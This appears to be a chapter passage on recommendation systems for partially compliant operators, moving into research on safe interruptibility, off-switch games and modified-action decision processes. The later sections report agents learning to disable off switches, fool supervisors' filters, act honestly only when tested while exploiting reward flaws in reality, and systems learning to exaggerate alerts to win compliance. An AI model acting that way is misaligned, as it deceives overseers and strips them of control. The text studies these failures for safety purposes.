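Planning for slow pilots is one case of the more general problem of what to recommend to someone who will follow only some of the advice. Most recommendation software recommends the best decision as if the operator were certain to carry it out. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet study this problem in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, first released in 2022.

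### A mixture of advice and habit

Their model is a Markov decision process with two extra inputs, baseline practice and the adherence rate θ. If π_alg is the recommended policy and π_base is baseline practice, operators end up carrying out the effective policy

π_eff = θ · π_alg + (1 − θ) · π_base.

At each step, the operator follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she would have done without it. The designer takes θ and baseline practice as given and looks for the recommendations that maximize expected total reward under this partial compliance. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this problem an adherence-aware MDP.

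Suppose a patient in intensive care is well enough to move to an ordinary ward, provided the nurses there monitor her more closely than usual. Moving her is worth 10 if the extra monitoring follows and −20 if it doesn't. Keeping her in intensive care is worth 6. Under baseline practice, such patients stay in intensive care and ward nurses don't do the extra monitoring. If everyone complied, the best plan would be to move her and monitor her more closely.

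Now suppose staff follow each recommendation with probability θ, independently of what happened before. Once the patient is on the ward, her expected value is 10θ − 20(1 − θ), or 30θ − 20. She gets there with probability θ and otherwise stays where she is, so advising the move is worth

θ(30θ − 20) + 6(1 − θ).

| Adherence rate | Value of advising the move | Value of advising staff to keep her |
|---|---|---|
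| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 0.43 | 0.4 | 6 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |

Advising the move is better only when θ exceeds about 0.87. The worst result comes at an adherence rate of 0.43, because staff then move many patients and fail to monitor most of them. If staff ignored the system completely, no patients would come to harm.

Let θ₁ be the probability that the doctor follows the advice to move the patient and θ₂ the probability that the ward nurses follow the advice to monitor her. The expected value is θ₁(30θ₂ − 20) + 6(1 − θ₁). For any θ₁ above zero, this exceeds 6, the value of not moving her, only when θ₂ is above about 0.87. If the nurses monitor only 70 percent of patients, persuading more doctors to move them lowers the expected value.

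### How the best advice changes with θ

To solve the problem, the system works backwards from later states to earlier ones. The value of state s is

V(s) = θ · maxₐ Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Σₐ π_base(a | s) · Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to. An ordinary planner uses only the maximum and so would value the ward at 10. This one values it at 30θ − 20 and then compares that with 6. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the calculation is equivalent to an ordinary MDP with altered rewards and probabilities, so standard methods can solve it. The best advice can always be a single fixed action for each state.

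They also prove that for any adherence rate θ strictly between 0 and 1, and any number M, there is a decision problem in which ignoring θ and recommending the ordinary optimal plan does worse than baseline practice by at least M. In the problem they construct, the ordinary plan takes the operator through an unfamiliar state for a small gain. Her habits in that state lead to a permanent loss, and the less the planner discounts the future, the more that loss adds up.

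The intensive care example shows the same effect as the harm from missed monitoring grows. At 95 percent adherence, advising the move is worth about −0.2 if that harm is −200, and about −86 if it is −2,000. The theorem means that a high adherence rate alone can't show that a plan is safe. It doesn't mean that every system is at such risk, because it allows a different problem for each θ and M, and the possible harm in a particular hospital has some limit.

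If the advice is optimal for the actual adherence rate θ, the result is never worse than baseline practice, because the system can always recommend what people already do. With such advice, higher adherence never worsens the result. The best advice stays the same over ranges of θ, so small errors in θ often don't matter. The advice that is optimal under full adherence remains optimal for all rates above some threshold below 1. If baseline practice is the best advice at one rate, it is also the best at every lower rate.

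The adherence rate θ doesn't affect the best recommendation when each decision has no influence on the next. For a series of unrelated patients who each need one treatment, the system should recommend the best treatment however often doctors follow it. This assumes θ is the same for every recommendation. Orders at Alibaba were also separate decisions, but its packers followed some instructions more readily than others, so changing the advice still saved time. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to adherence rates that vary with the state and the recommended action.

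The two numerical studies give more moderate results than the theorem. In one, a machine wears out in stages, and the operator repeatedly chooses whether to repair it or wait. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient who may improve, worsen or die. Higher doses are more invasive but make deterioration less likely.

| Problem | Baseline practice | Ordinary optimum is still the best advice when θ is at least | Largest loss from ignoring θ |
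|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 0.88 | 13.3% |
| Patient | Always a low dose | 0.82 | 6.5% |
| Patient | Always a medium dose | 0.51 | 1.0% |
| Patient | Always a high dose | 0.20 | Close to 0 |

The losses depend heavily on what people do when they ignore the advice. In this model, a doctor who habitually gives high doses will overtreat some patients, but that does far less damage than undertreating sick ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend testing any plan against a range of adherence rates before deployment. They simulated their patients and machines, so the percentages show how sensitive such plans can be to partial compliance but don't predict the loss in a real hospital.

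### Two meanings of 70 percent

The formula assumes that a person who followed the last recommendation is no more likely than anyone else to follow the next. In an appendix, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider an operator who decides once whether to follow the whole plan. If 70 percent of hospital teams both move and monitor the patient, and the other 30 percent do neither, advising the move is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. If teams decide on each step independently, at the same 70 percent rate, it is worth 2.5. When people decide once on the whole plan, the ordinary optimum is always the best advice. A hospital therefore needs to know how often monitoring follows a move, which an overall adherence rate doesn't show.

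The mixture also treats disobedience as a return to habit, whatever the reason. Suppose nurses skip the extra monitoring for 30 percent of patients, but only those they can see will do well without it. Missed monitoring then causes no harm, and a system that attributes −20 to each case will be far too cautious. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet acknowledge that when the ordinary plan is optimal, deviations in their model can never improve on it. The model is therefore a poor guide to cases like the car-parts merchants', who had information about new products that the software lacked.

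People can also adjust a recommendation instead of following it or returning to their habits. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examined choices among many possible treatment plans. When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the recommended ones were more likely to be good than plans further away. A doctor who starts from a bad recommendation and adjusts it may therefore do well, but a mixture of following advice and returning to habit does not include her choice.

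### Estimating θ

The share of decisions that match the advice is an imperfect estimate of θ because a match can be a coincidence, as it was for pilots who were already descending when told to descend. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet call this a censorship problem.

Suppose a hospital's log contains 100 recommendations. Sixty of them match what staff would have done anyway, and staff carry out all 60. The other 40 ask for a change, and staff carry out 28. The log shows 88 percent adherence, just above the threshold of 0.87, so the system recommends moving the patient. But staff followed only 70 percent of the recommendations that asked them to change something, and both the move and the monitoring are changes. At that rate the advice is worth 2.5. If m is the share of decisions that match and b is the share that would have matched without advice, then

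θ = (m − b) / (1 − b).

Here that is (0.88 − 0.60) / 0.40, or 0.70. To find b, the hospital needs to see what staff do without advice, for example by withholding it from a random set of cases.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that if the hospital knows only that θ lies in some range, the best cautious plan is the one for the lowest value in the range. Suppose θ is between 0.7 and 0.95. Planning for 0.7 means keeping the patient, which is worth 6. If θ is really 0.95, the hospital gives up a plan worth 8.4. But if it recommends the move and θ is 0.7, it loses 3.5 compared with baseline practice.

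Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, take the opposite approach. Their algorithm starts by assuming that people follow all advice, then lowers its adherence estimates as refusals accumulate. Since higher adherence can only raise the best achievable result, the algorithm tries promising advice until the evidence counts against it. When it already has models of the environment and people's habits, it needs less data than general-purpose learning methods. The experiments use games, where a crash ends one round, but in intensive care, each recommendation made before the system had learned that θ was 0.7 would carry an average loss of 3.5. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) similarly learns which advice works without a prior model of the environment.

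A single compliance rate also leaves out what people do when they refuse. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (Bang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that a particular driver will accept a particular route. The model predicted compliance with 86 percent accuracy in simulated data covering 200 days. But the data record only whether drivers complied, so the researchers assume that those who refuse spread evenly over the other routes. If most of them take the same motorway, the system will underestimate the congestion there.

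### Learning from private records

Ma and colleagues try to learn the effects of the whole distribution P(a | r, x) without revealing individual responses. Operators have reason to care about this, because a log of who disobeys could also help a manager to discipline them. The method works as follows:

1. The system chooses a recommendation to investigate.
2. A trusted server draws a random batch of records showing what people did after that recommendation. It adds random noise to each record before sending it.
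3. The system rounds each noisy record to the nearest possible action. It knows how much noise the server adds on average, so it can correct the estimated loss.
4. It updates its estimates and chooses another recommendation, favouring those that look good or about which it knows little.

In one simulation, a driving assistant recommends one of five accelerations. Gentle acceleration is the best recommendation if drivers obey. But at 45 percent compliance, drivers who receive that advice brake fairly firmly 38.5 percent of the time. Drivers told to hold their speed are more likely to accelerate instead, which does less harm. The expected loss is 1.02 for recommending gentle acceleration and 0.92 for a steady speed. At 80 percent compliance, gentle acceleration becomes the better advice by a very small margin.

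The private records are sometimes unnecessary. In this example, knowing that at most 10 percent of drivers' responses will differ from the advice is enough to prove that gentle acceleration is the best recommendation, whatever those responses are.

The privacy protection depends on a number, ε, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any particular output. At the lowest noise level, which Ma and colleagues used to compare their method with advice that ignores compliance, ε was between about 13 and 16. This protection is weak, because an ε of 15.6 allows the probability to change by a factor of almost six million. At the highest noise level, ε was 0.45 and the factor about 1.6, but the recommendations were noticeably worse. The simulation also had 3.2 million records for each recommendation in a single traffic situation, far more than a hospital ward could collect.

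### When to say nothing

A system can also leave a decision to the operator. Chen and colleagues add a "defer" option, which leaves the operator to follow her usual practice, and subtract a penalty β from the reward each time the system gives advice. The system then gives advice only when following its plan from that point on is worth at least β more than deferring until the end. A user can instead set a limit, such as three pieces of advice per session. Advice is least useful to people who already perform well and to those who probably won't follow it.

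They tested this on a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, in which a bird collects stars and must avoid walls. One simulated player chased stars and the other avoided walls. With β set to 0.3, the system advised the star-chaser mainly near walls and the wall-avoider mainly where there were stars to collect. These players followed fixed rules, so the experiment can't show whether real people would welcome the advice or find it distracting.

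In the intensive care example, silence and advice to keep the patient have the same result, because staff keep her either way. Silence is better, however, if unnecessary advice makes people less likely to follow later advice. Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model this fatigue in *When not to help*. Each time the system gives a person correct advice she didn't need, her adherence rate falls by 30 percent of its current value. Three such messages in a row reduce it from 1 to 0.34. Advice that prevents a mistake raises it again.

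The system can't observe the adherence rate, so it infers the rate from the person's decisions. In one simulation, 91 percent of decisions were correct when the system planned for fatigue, compared with 85 percent when it always gave advice and 77 percent when it never did. In a wider set of simulations with the same settings, the advantage over constant advice was only three percentage points. It disappeared when the person made mistakes in 20 percent of familiar situations, since almost any advice might then be useful. Steyvers and Mayer also assume that the advice is always right, and they have not tested their account of fatigue on people.

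Experiments with people suggest that how advice is delivered also matters. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) compared advice that participants requested with advice shown by a learned policy. The policy showed advice only when the estimated reduction in a person's expected error was large enough. Across two studies, 545 people classified either noisy images or possibly fraudulent emails.

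For images, people were right 80 percent of the time when the policy determined whether they saw advice and 77 percent when they decided for themselves. For emails, the rates did not differ significantly (82 and 83 percent). On comparable emails, participants followed 96 percent of the advice they requested but only 85 percent of the advice that appeared automatically. People may request advice when they are already prepared to follow it, so the gap doesn't show that leaving the request out makes them less likely to comply. But an adherence rate measured with a "help" button will probably be too high for a system that shows advice automatically.

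### Advice that relies on people to override it

In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess design recommendations around the operator's private information. They separate cases where the operator will follow any recommendation from cases where she will ignore it. A recommendation affects the outcome only in the first group, so the system should choose the one that suits those cases, even if it would be wrong in the others.

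They tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. The participant knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60 percent of sales applicants and 40 percent of communications applicants.

One algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of all applicants of that type were good. Another left engineers out of this calculation, because participants could recognise them as good without help. The first algorithm recommended hiring type E, and the second recommended rejecting it. The second gave worse advice about type E engineers, but McLaughlin and Spiess expected participants to override that advice.

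Participants made the best decision 69.5 percent of the time without advice, 76.2 percent with the first algorithm and 81.6 percent with the second. They departed from the second algorithm's advice more often than the first's, in 25.6 percent of cases compared with 19.7 percent, so a company that judged the algorithms by adherence would have chosen the worse one.

This worked under favourable conditions, in which participants saw the full distribution of applicants and an explanation of their algorithm. The advantage was stronger among those who answered every question about the algorithm correctly, and the results for the rest were noisy. A more complicated algorithm, which sometimes withheld its recommendation, would have been best for perfectly rational participants but did no better than the simpler one in practice. In a real company, the designer may also not know what information managers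 have or which recommendations they will ignore.

### When advice also teaches

Advice that suits people's present abilities may prevent them from improving. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with an algorithm that chooses which tests a doctor should use to predict a patient's risk. Suppose test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor gives its result far too much weight. She understands test 2 perfectly and test 3 fairly well.

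If the doctor uses all three tests, her expected squared error for the first patient is 0.2525. With only tests 2 and 3, it is 0.0925. The algorithm should therefore leave out test 1, the best test, if the goal is to minimize error for only one patient. But suppose the doctor learns the correct weight for a test after using it once. From the second patient onwards, her error is then zero with all three tests and 0.09 without test 1. Over three patients, the total error is 0.2525 with test 1 and 0.2725 without it.

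Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests when it gives more weight to future patients or when the doctor learns faster. The first patient is still put at risk while the doctor learns. In the intensive care example, a system that always recommends keeping the patient avoids that risk, but ward nurses never get to practice the extra monitoring. Training them outside live cases could raise θ without putting a patient at risk.

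### Is the advice still sincere?

At an adherence rate of 0.7, the system recommends keeping the patient in intensive care, although it calculates that moving and monitoring her would be better. A doctor will read the recommendation as a judgment about the patient. The doctor may then tell the family that their mother is too ill to move, or delay planning her recovery. Noti and colleagues raise a similar concern, asking whether adapting information to a person's limitations simplifies the information or manipulates the person.

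One answer is that a recommendation is a proposal for action, and keeping the patient is the best action given what the staff will probably do. Human advisers make the same kind of adjustment. A doctor may prescribe a slightly less effective once-a-day drug because the patient would forget doses of one taken four times a day. Recommending the move while knowing that monitoring will often fail would be no more honest, and the patient would bear the consequences.

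The doctor who prescribes the simpler drug can explain why and let the patient object, but the hospital's recommendation comes without its reason and relies on an average. A careful team that would certainly monitor the patient gets advice worth 6 when it could have achieved 10. The doctor who receives the recommendation also remains responsible for the decision without knowing what she is choosing between. The objection is right about the unexplained recommendation, but it doesn't follow that the system should recommend the move to everyone.

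Conditional advice can resolve much of this conflict. The screen could display, "If a nurse has confirmed extra monitoring for tonight, move the patient. Otherwise, keep her in intensive care." Suppose staff can confirm monitoring for 70 percent of patients and always carry it out once confirmed. They move those patients and keep the others, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The advice now holds for both careful and overstretched teams, and it shows the hospital what prevents the better plan.

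Staff must be able to check the condition beforehand. If nurses confirm the monitoring but fail to carry it out for one patient in ten, the conditional advice is worth 6.7. If they fail for one in five, it is worth 4.6, less than keeping everyone in intensive care. The conditional advice is therefore better only if confirmed monitoring takes place more than 87 percent of the time, the same threshold as before. A busy doctor may read only the word "move", which is a reason to put the condition first. Where there is no time to read a condition, as in a cockpit, operators can learn the assumptions behind the advice during training.

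Telling operators about those assumptions may change how they respond. A doctor who knows that the system expects poor monitoring may start to discount every recommendation to keep a patient, including those for patients who are too ill to move. With unconditional advice, she can't tell which recommendations those are. Staff who dislike moving patients could also deliberately refuse advice to move them, so that the system lowers its estimate of θ and stops giving that advice. Couriers who declined low-paying orders to raise their pay reasoned similarly.

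A design can still work when people know about it. Participants in the hiring game did better when they understood how the algorithm chose its recommendations. But that explanation told them what information the algorithm lacked, which is easier to accept than being told that it was built on the assumption that they will neglect their work. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that, as in Raji and Liu's models of judges, people's responses can depend on the whole rule for giving advice. A hospital that changes or explains its rule should therefore measure θ again.

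Once θ, the estimated compliance rate, falls below 0.87, the system recommends keeping every patient. Staff would do that anyway, so the log no longer contains evidence of whether they would follow different advice. Nurses' compliance could rise to 95 percent without the estimate changing. The hospital could still detect the improvement by checking how reliably nurses carry out extra monitoring for patients who reach the ward by other routes.

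## Learning systems whose actions people change

The intensive-care planner took people's habits as given and computed its advice in advance. A system that learns from results has a further problem, because when people change its decisions, they also change the data it learns from.

### Who gets the credit

Suppose hospital software recommends the standard dose of a drug for 1,000 patients. Half have a mild form of the illness and half a severe form, but their records don't show which. Ninety percent of the mild cases recover, whether they get the standard dose or a high one. Among the severe cases, 50 percent recover on the standard dose and 70 percent on the high dose. Doctors recognise 300 of the 500 severe cases at the bedside and give those patients the high dose instead.

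In total, 760 patients recover. If the log contains only the recommendation and the outcome, the software learns that the standard dose works for 76 percent of patients. If everyone had taken that dose, 700 patients, or 70 percent, would have recovered. The other 60 recovered because doctors rejected the recommendation, and the hospital would lose those recoveries if it let an automatic dispenser carry out the recommendations.

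The figure of 76 percent does correctly describe what happens when the software recommends the standard dose to these particular doctors. It stops being correct when their habits change, for example because they come to trust the software.

Recording the recommended decision r and the implemented decision a separately reveals the 300 changes. But the software can still draw the wrong conclusion from them:

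| Dose the patient received | Patients | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 700 | 550 | 79% |
| High | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The high dose never hurts anyone in this example, but it now looks harmful because doctors gave it to sicker patients and the software has no data on how sick they were. The same confounding affected the TREWS study. If doctors also recorded why they changed the dose, the software could at least separate out the patients they recognised as severely ill.

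Random variation in the recommendations gets around the missing information. Suppose the software recommends the high dose for another 1,000 patients, chosen at random from the same population, and doctors always agree. In that group, 80 percent recover, so recommending the high dose raises recovery by four percentage points. It also raises the share of patients who receive that dose from 30 to 100 percent. The average benefit to the patients whose dose it changed is therefore

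(0.80 − 0.76) / (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. This calculation assumes that the recommendation affects recovery only through the dose, and that no doctor does the opposite of whatever the software advises. It gives no information about the 300 patients whom doctors put on the high dose anyway, who gain the most from it. A hospital can also randomise only between doses that doctors consider acceptable, and it needs a truthful record of a, which a scan of a copied wristband doesn't provide.

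Retraining a sepsis model on records affected by how doctors respond to its alerts can make it underestimate risk more each time. Suppose 100 patients share a pattern that triggers an alert, and 30 of them have sepsis. The records count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order a culture and antibiotics. Doctors dismiss the alert for ten of the 30 and don't order them, so the retrained model estimates the risk for this pattern at 20 percent. If the alert threshold is 25 percent, the next patients with the pattern get no alert, doctors miss more cases, and the recorded risk falls again. To break the cycle, the hospital could have clinicians review the charts of a random sample of patients, with and without alerts, and train the model on the reviewers' diagnoses.

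### Safe interruptibility

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If people sometimes stop it, the agent may learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward for that trip. The robot learns to stay indoors because the outdoor job brings only about 0.5 on average, even though the person wanted to keep it dry, not to discourage it from bringing in boxes. In a worse case, an agent could learn to disable the button that stops it.

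Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training leave no lasting bias, so that it eventually acts as though nobody would interrupt it again. In their model, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another, π_stop, such as one that backs away from a cliff. The policy that the agent carries out in state s is

π_int(a | s) = q · I(s) · π_stop(a | s) + (1 − q · I(s)) · π(a | s),

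where I(s) is a function built into the agent that assesses, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether it should stop following π in state s, for example because someone has sent a stop signal. An interruption then starts with probability q · I(s), so q limits how often interruptions take effect. Neither number is the probability that a person presses the button. The formula resembles the θ mixture, but here the designers want the agent to learn as if the second policy didn't exist.

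If people always stopped the agent in some state, it could never learn what its other actions there would do. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep q, the probability that the stop button works, below 1 at first and let it approach 1 over time, so the button sometimes fails early in training. That may be tolerable in a simulator, but not where a failed stop could cause real harm.

Whether an agent learns from interruptions depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. When an action brings reward R and leads to state s′, both methods move the old estimate towards a target:

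- Q-learning: R + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: R + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent takes next

Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best available action comes next, even if a person has just forced a different one. Sarsa uses the next action taken, so forced actions lower its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong construct a small decision problem in which taking interruptions into account changes what an agent does. The agent can stay where it is and receive a reward of 0.9 at every step, or move to a second state and receive 1. In the second state, the same action gives 1 again unless someone interrupts, in which case it gives nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2 if nobody interrupts. If people interrupt at least half the time in the second state, moving is worth less than 1.75. A Q-learning agent still values the move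 at 2 and makes it. An agent that takes the interruptions into account stays in the first state, so nobody ever interrupts it.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa so. It also shows that even an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment can be safely interruptible. A sufficiently capable agent therefore doesn't have to resist being stopped, but this result covers only agents designed to learn in this way, and it assumes that their designers have given them the right rewards.

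### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to almost any way of changing an agent's actions. They add one element to an ordinary Markov decision process,

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this is simply π(a | s). They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process, or MAMDP. The θ mixture is a special case, and so is a safety filter that blocks forbidden actions.

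P_A can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as its current choice. For example, a supervisor might test the agent in a simulation before letting it act in the real world. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model as a causal diagram and clarifies that the agent sees the current state when it decides, but not how someone will change its decision.

An agent can avoid having its actions changed in two ways. It can move to situations where people interfere less, for example by hiding from them or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor lets its actions through, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

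They show that algorithms that are equivalent in an ordinary MDP respond differently in a MAMDP:

- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most. They adapt to anything that affects reward, including the supervisor, and have both incentives.
- Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody changed its actions, and has neither incentive.
- "Virtual" Sarsa calculates its target with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy. It reaches the same result as Q-learning.
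- "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that takes place. It takes future modifications into account but ignores the current one, so it has only the state incentive. In some problems it has no stable solution.

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa apply to agents that store a separate value for every action in every state and keep trying all of those actions indefinitely. Large neural networks don't work this way, so the proofs don't apply to language models.

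Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small game about oversight. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10 percent of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in the real task, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3.

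They also used two grid worlds from earlier work by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves then become random. The expected rewards below follow from the rules of the oversight game.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | Behaviour in the simulation | Expected reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
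|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Works honestly | 2.7 | Yes | No |

All four algorithms learned to exploit the flaw in the real task, and the oversight game gave the same result in each of 100 training runs. An agent that did both tasks as intended would have earned 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the flaw and were repeatedly caught. Empirical Sarsa switched to the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies did the task as intended in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality, which earned the most and gave the supervisor no sign that anything was wrong. Langlois and Everitt therefore argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be the best agents, despite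 earning the least, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is faulty.

The grid worlds show a cost of ignoring modifications. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they took no account of the random moves that followed. (Individual runs of virtual Sarsa sometimes switched strategies in the off-switch game.)

In the intensive-care example, Q-learning would likewise value a patient's place on the ward at 10, as if nurses always did the extra monitoring, and recommend moving her there even at an adherence rate of 0.7. Empirical Sarsa would learn the value 30θ − 20, the same value the adherence-aware planner calculates, and recommend keeping her in intensive care. But an agent that learns to avoid wards where nurses neglect monitoring can also learn to avoid wards where nurses are right to overrule it.

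Designers have some control over this because they choose which action to log. If the whisky game records the move the agent chose, instead of the random one that replaced it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. A hospital could likewise record the recommendation, r, when staff forget to follow it, so that the system plans around forgetfulness, and the action taken, a, when a doctor deliberately overrides it, so that the system doesn't learn to avoid being overridden. The hospital would need to tell forgetting from deliberate overrides, which is impossible with many of the logs described in earlier sections. The method also fails if the change to the action depends on the agent's whole policy, as in the oversight game.

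### Intervention as information

An agent that ignores interruptions doesn't resist them, but it also learns nothing from them, even though people often have a reason for stopping a machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) starts from this point and models a robot that tries to maximise value for a person but is unsure what that person values. The robot can act at once, disable its off switch, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person knows better than the robot whether the action is good, being switched off gives the robot useful evidence about its true objective.

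Suppose pharmacy software can change a prescription. The change is worth 10 if it suits the patient and −20 if it doesn't, and the software estimates a 90 percent chance that it does. Making the change at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the software first asks a pharmacist who always knows whether the change suits the patient, she approves the good changes and blocks the bad ones, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

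Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. Asking her is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e,

which exceeds 7 only when e is below about 18 percent. If the software is certain that the change is good, asking can only lose value, because her sole possible contribution is a mistake.

The software can also learn from her refusal. If she errs 5 percent of the time, a refusal raises the probability that the change was wrong from 10 to 68 percent. If she errs 30 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 21 percent.

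Later analyses reach similar conclusions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it knows the person is irrational and is too certain of what that person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't always enough. In the pharmacy example, if the pharmacist errs 20 percent of the time, asking her is worth 6.8 to the uncertain software, less than the 7 it gets by acting at once.

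This makes the robot's deference depend on how accurately it estimates its own uncertainty. Software that is confident in a wrong answer has no incentive to defer to a pharmacist, even though she could help the most in those cases. A hospital that wants her to be able to stop a change should therefore design the system so that no change can go ahead without her, whatever the software calculates. The game also assumes that the person who intervenes is the one whose interests count. When a courier declines a delivery in the hope of raising its pay, the refusal reveals something about couriers' interests but little about what the customer wants.

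### Obedience when people make mistakes

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders can always do better than one that just carries out the orders.

Suppose a nurse asks a supply robot for one of two kits. She names the right one 80 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent. A robot that obeys every order is right 80 percent of the time. A robot that has heard five orders for the same procedure and brings the kit she named most often is right 94 percent of the time. It sometimes disobeys her latest order, but when it does, that order is usually wrong.

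This advantage depends on the robot's model of the person and the task. If today's patient is allergic to latex and the robot has no data on allergies, the person's unusual order is correct, but the robot overrules it. Milli and colleagues examine how performance suffers when a robot's model omits features that matter to people or misjudges how rational they are. They also examine how the robot might detect such errors. They suggest that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, but err on the side of obedience.

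That is sensible when a robot can ask, since "You usually use the other kit, do you want this one?" takes a few seconds and catches most slips. It helps less when there is no time for a question. The result also compares only how well the two robots serve the person and doesn't measure how easily she can correct them. If a robot that usually guesses well is wrong about latex, she needs to be able to overrule it.

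### Objectives that reward compliance

Companies sometimes judge software by how often people follow its recommendations, which rewards a learning system for influencing those people. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 13 of whom have sepsis, and the system can choose the wording. If the alert gives the risk as 13 percent, nurses examine the 50 patients who look most ill and find 11 of the cases. If it reads "sepsis likely", they examine 90 patients and find 12. The hospital values each case found at 10 points and subtracts one point for each examination, because examinations take time from other patients. The first wording therefore scores 60 points and the second 30, even though nurses follow the second more often.

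| Wording | Cases found | Examinations | Hospital's score | Score with a one-point bonus per alert followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "13 percent risk" | 11 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| "Sepsis likely" | 12 | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The honest wording scores twice as high as the exaggerated wording on the hospital's own measure. Adding a bonus of one point for every alert that nurses follow gives the exaggerated wording the higher score. In this example, any bonus above 0.75 points has the same effect.

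Besides exaggerating, the system could earn the bonus by repeating alerts or copying in a nurse's manager until complying is less trouble than refusing. It could also conceal information that would lead nurses to refuse, as Uber did when it hid a trip's destination from drivers. Nobody has to program these tactics, because a learning system that can vary its wording, timing and recipients will tend to repeat whatever earned the bonus before.

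Removing the bonus for compliance doesn't fully solve the problem. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, agents trained with evolution strategies had no such bonus but still learned to mislead the supervisor, because interventions reduced their reward. A scheduling system that earns points for filled shifts might similarly learn to send requests late at night, when the only manager on duty is new and approves everything.

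Designers can reduce these incentives by keeping the wording and the choice of recipients fixed, so that the system learns only which recommendation to make. They can also count a justified refusal as a success, since people in the hiring game followed the better algorithm less often.

### What language models' guidelines say about disagreement

Developers of language models also publish rules for how a model should respond when people correct it. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

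日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) describes a new OpenAI principle on human oversight that no instruction in a conversation may override. The model must accept that it can be wrong even when it is confident, and that its judgment doesn't take precedence over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and stop a task when they tell it to. It may not hide relevant information or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. If it disagrees with an authorised decision, it should raise its concerns through legitimate channels where they exist.

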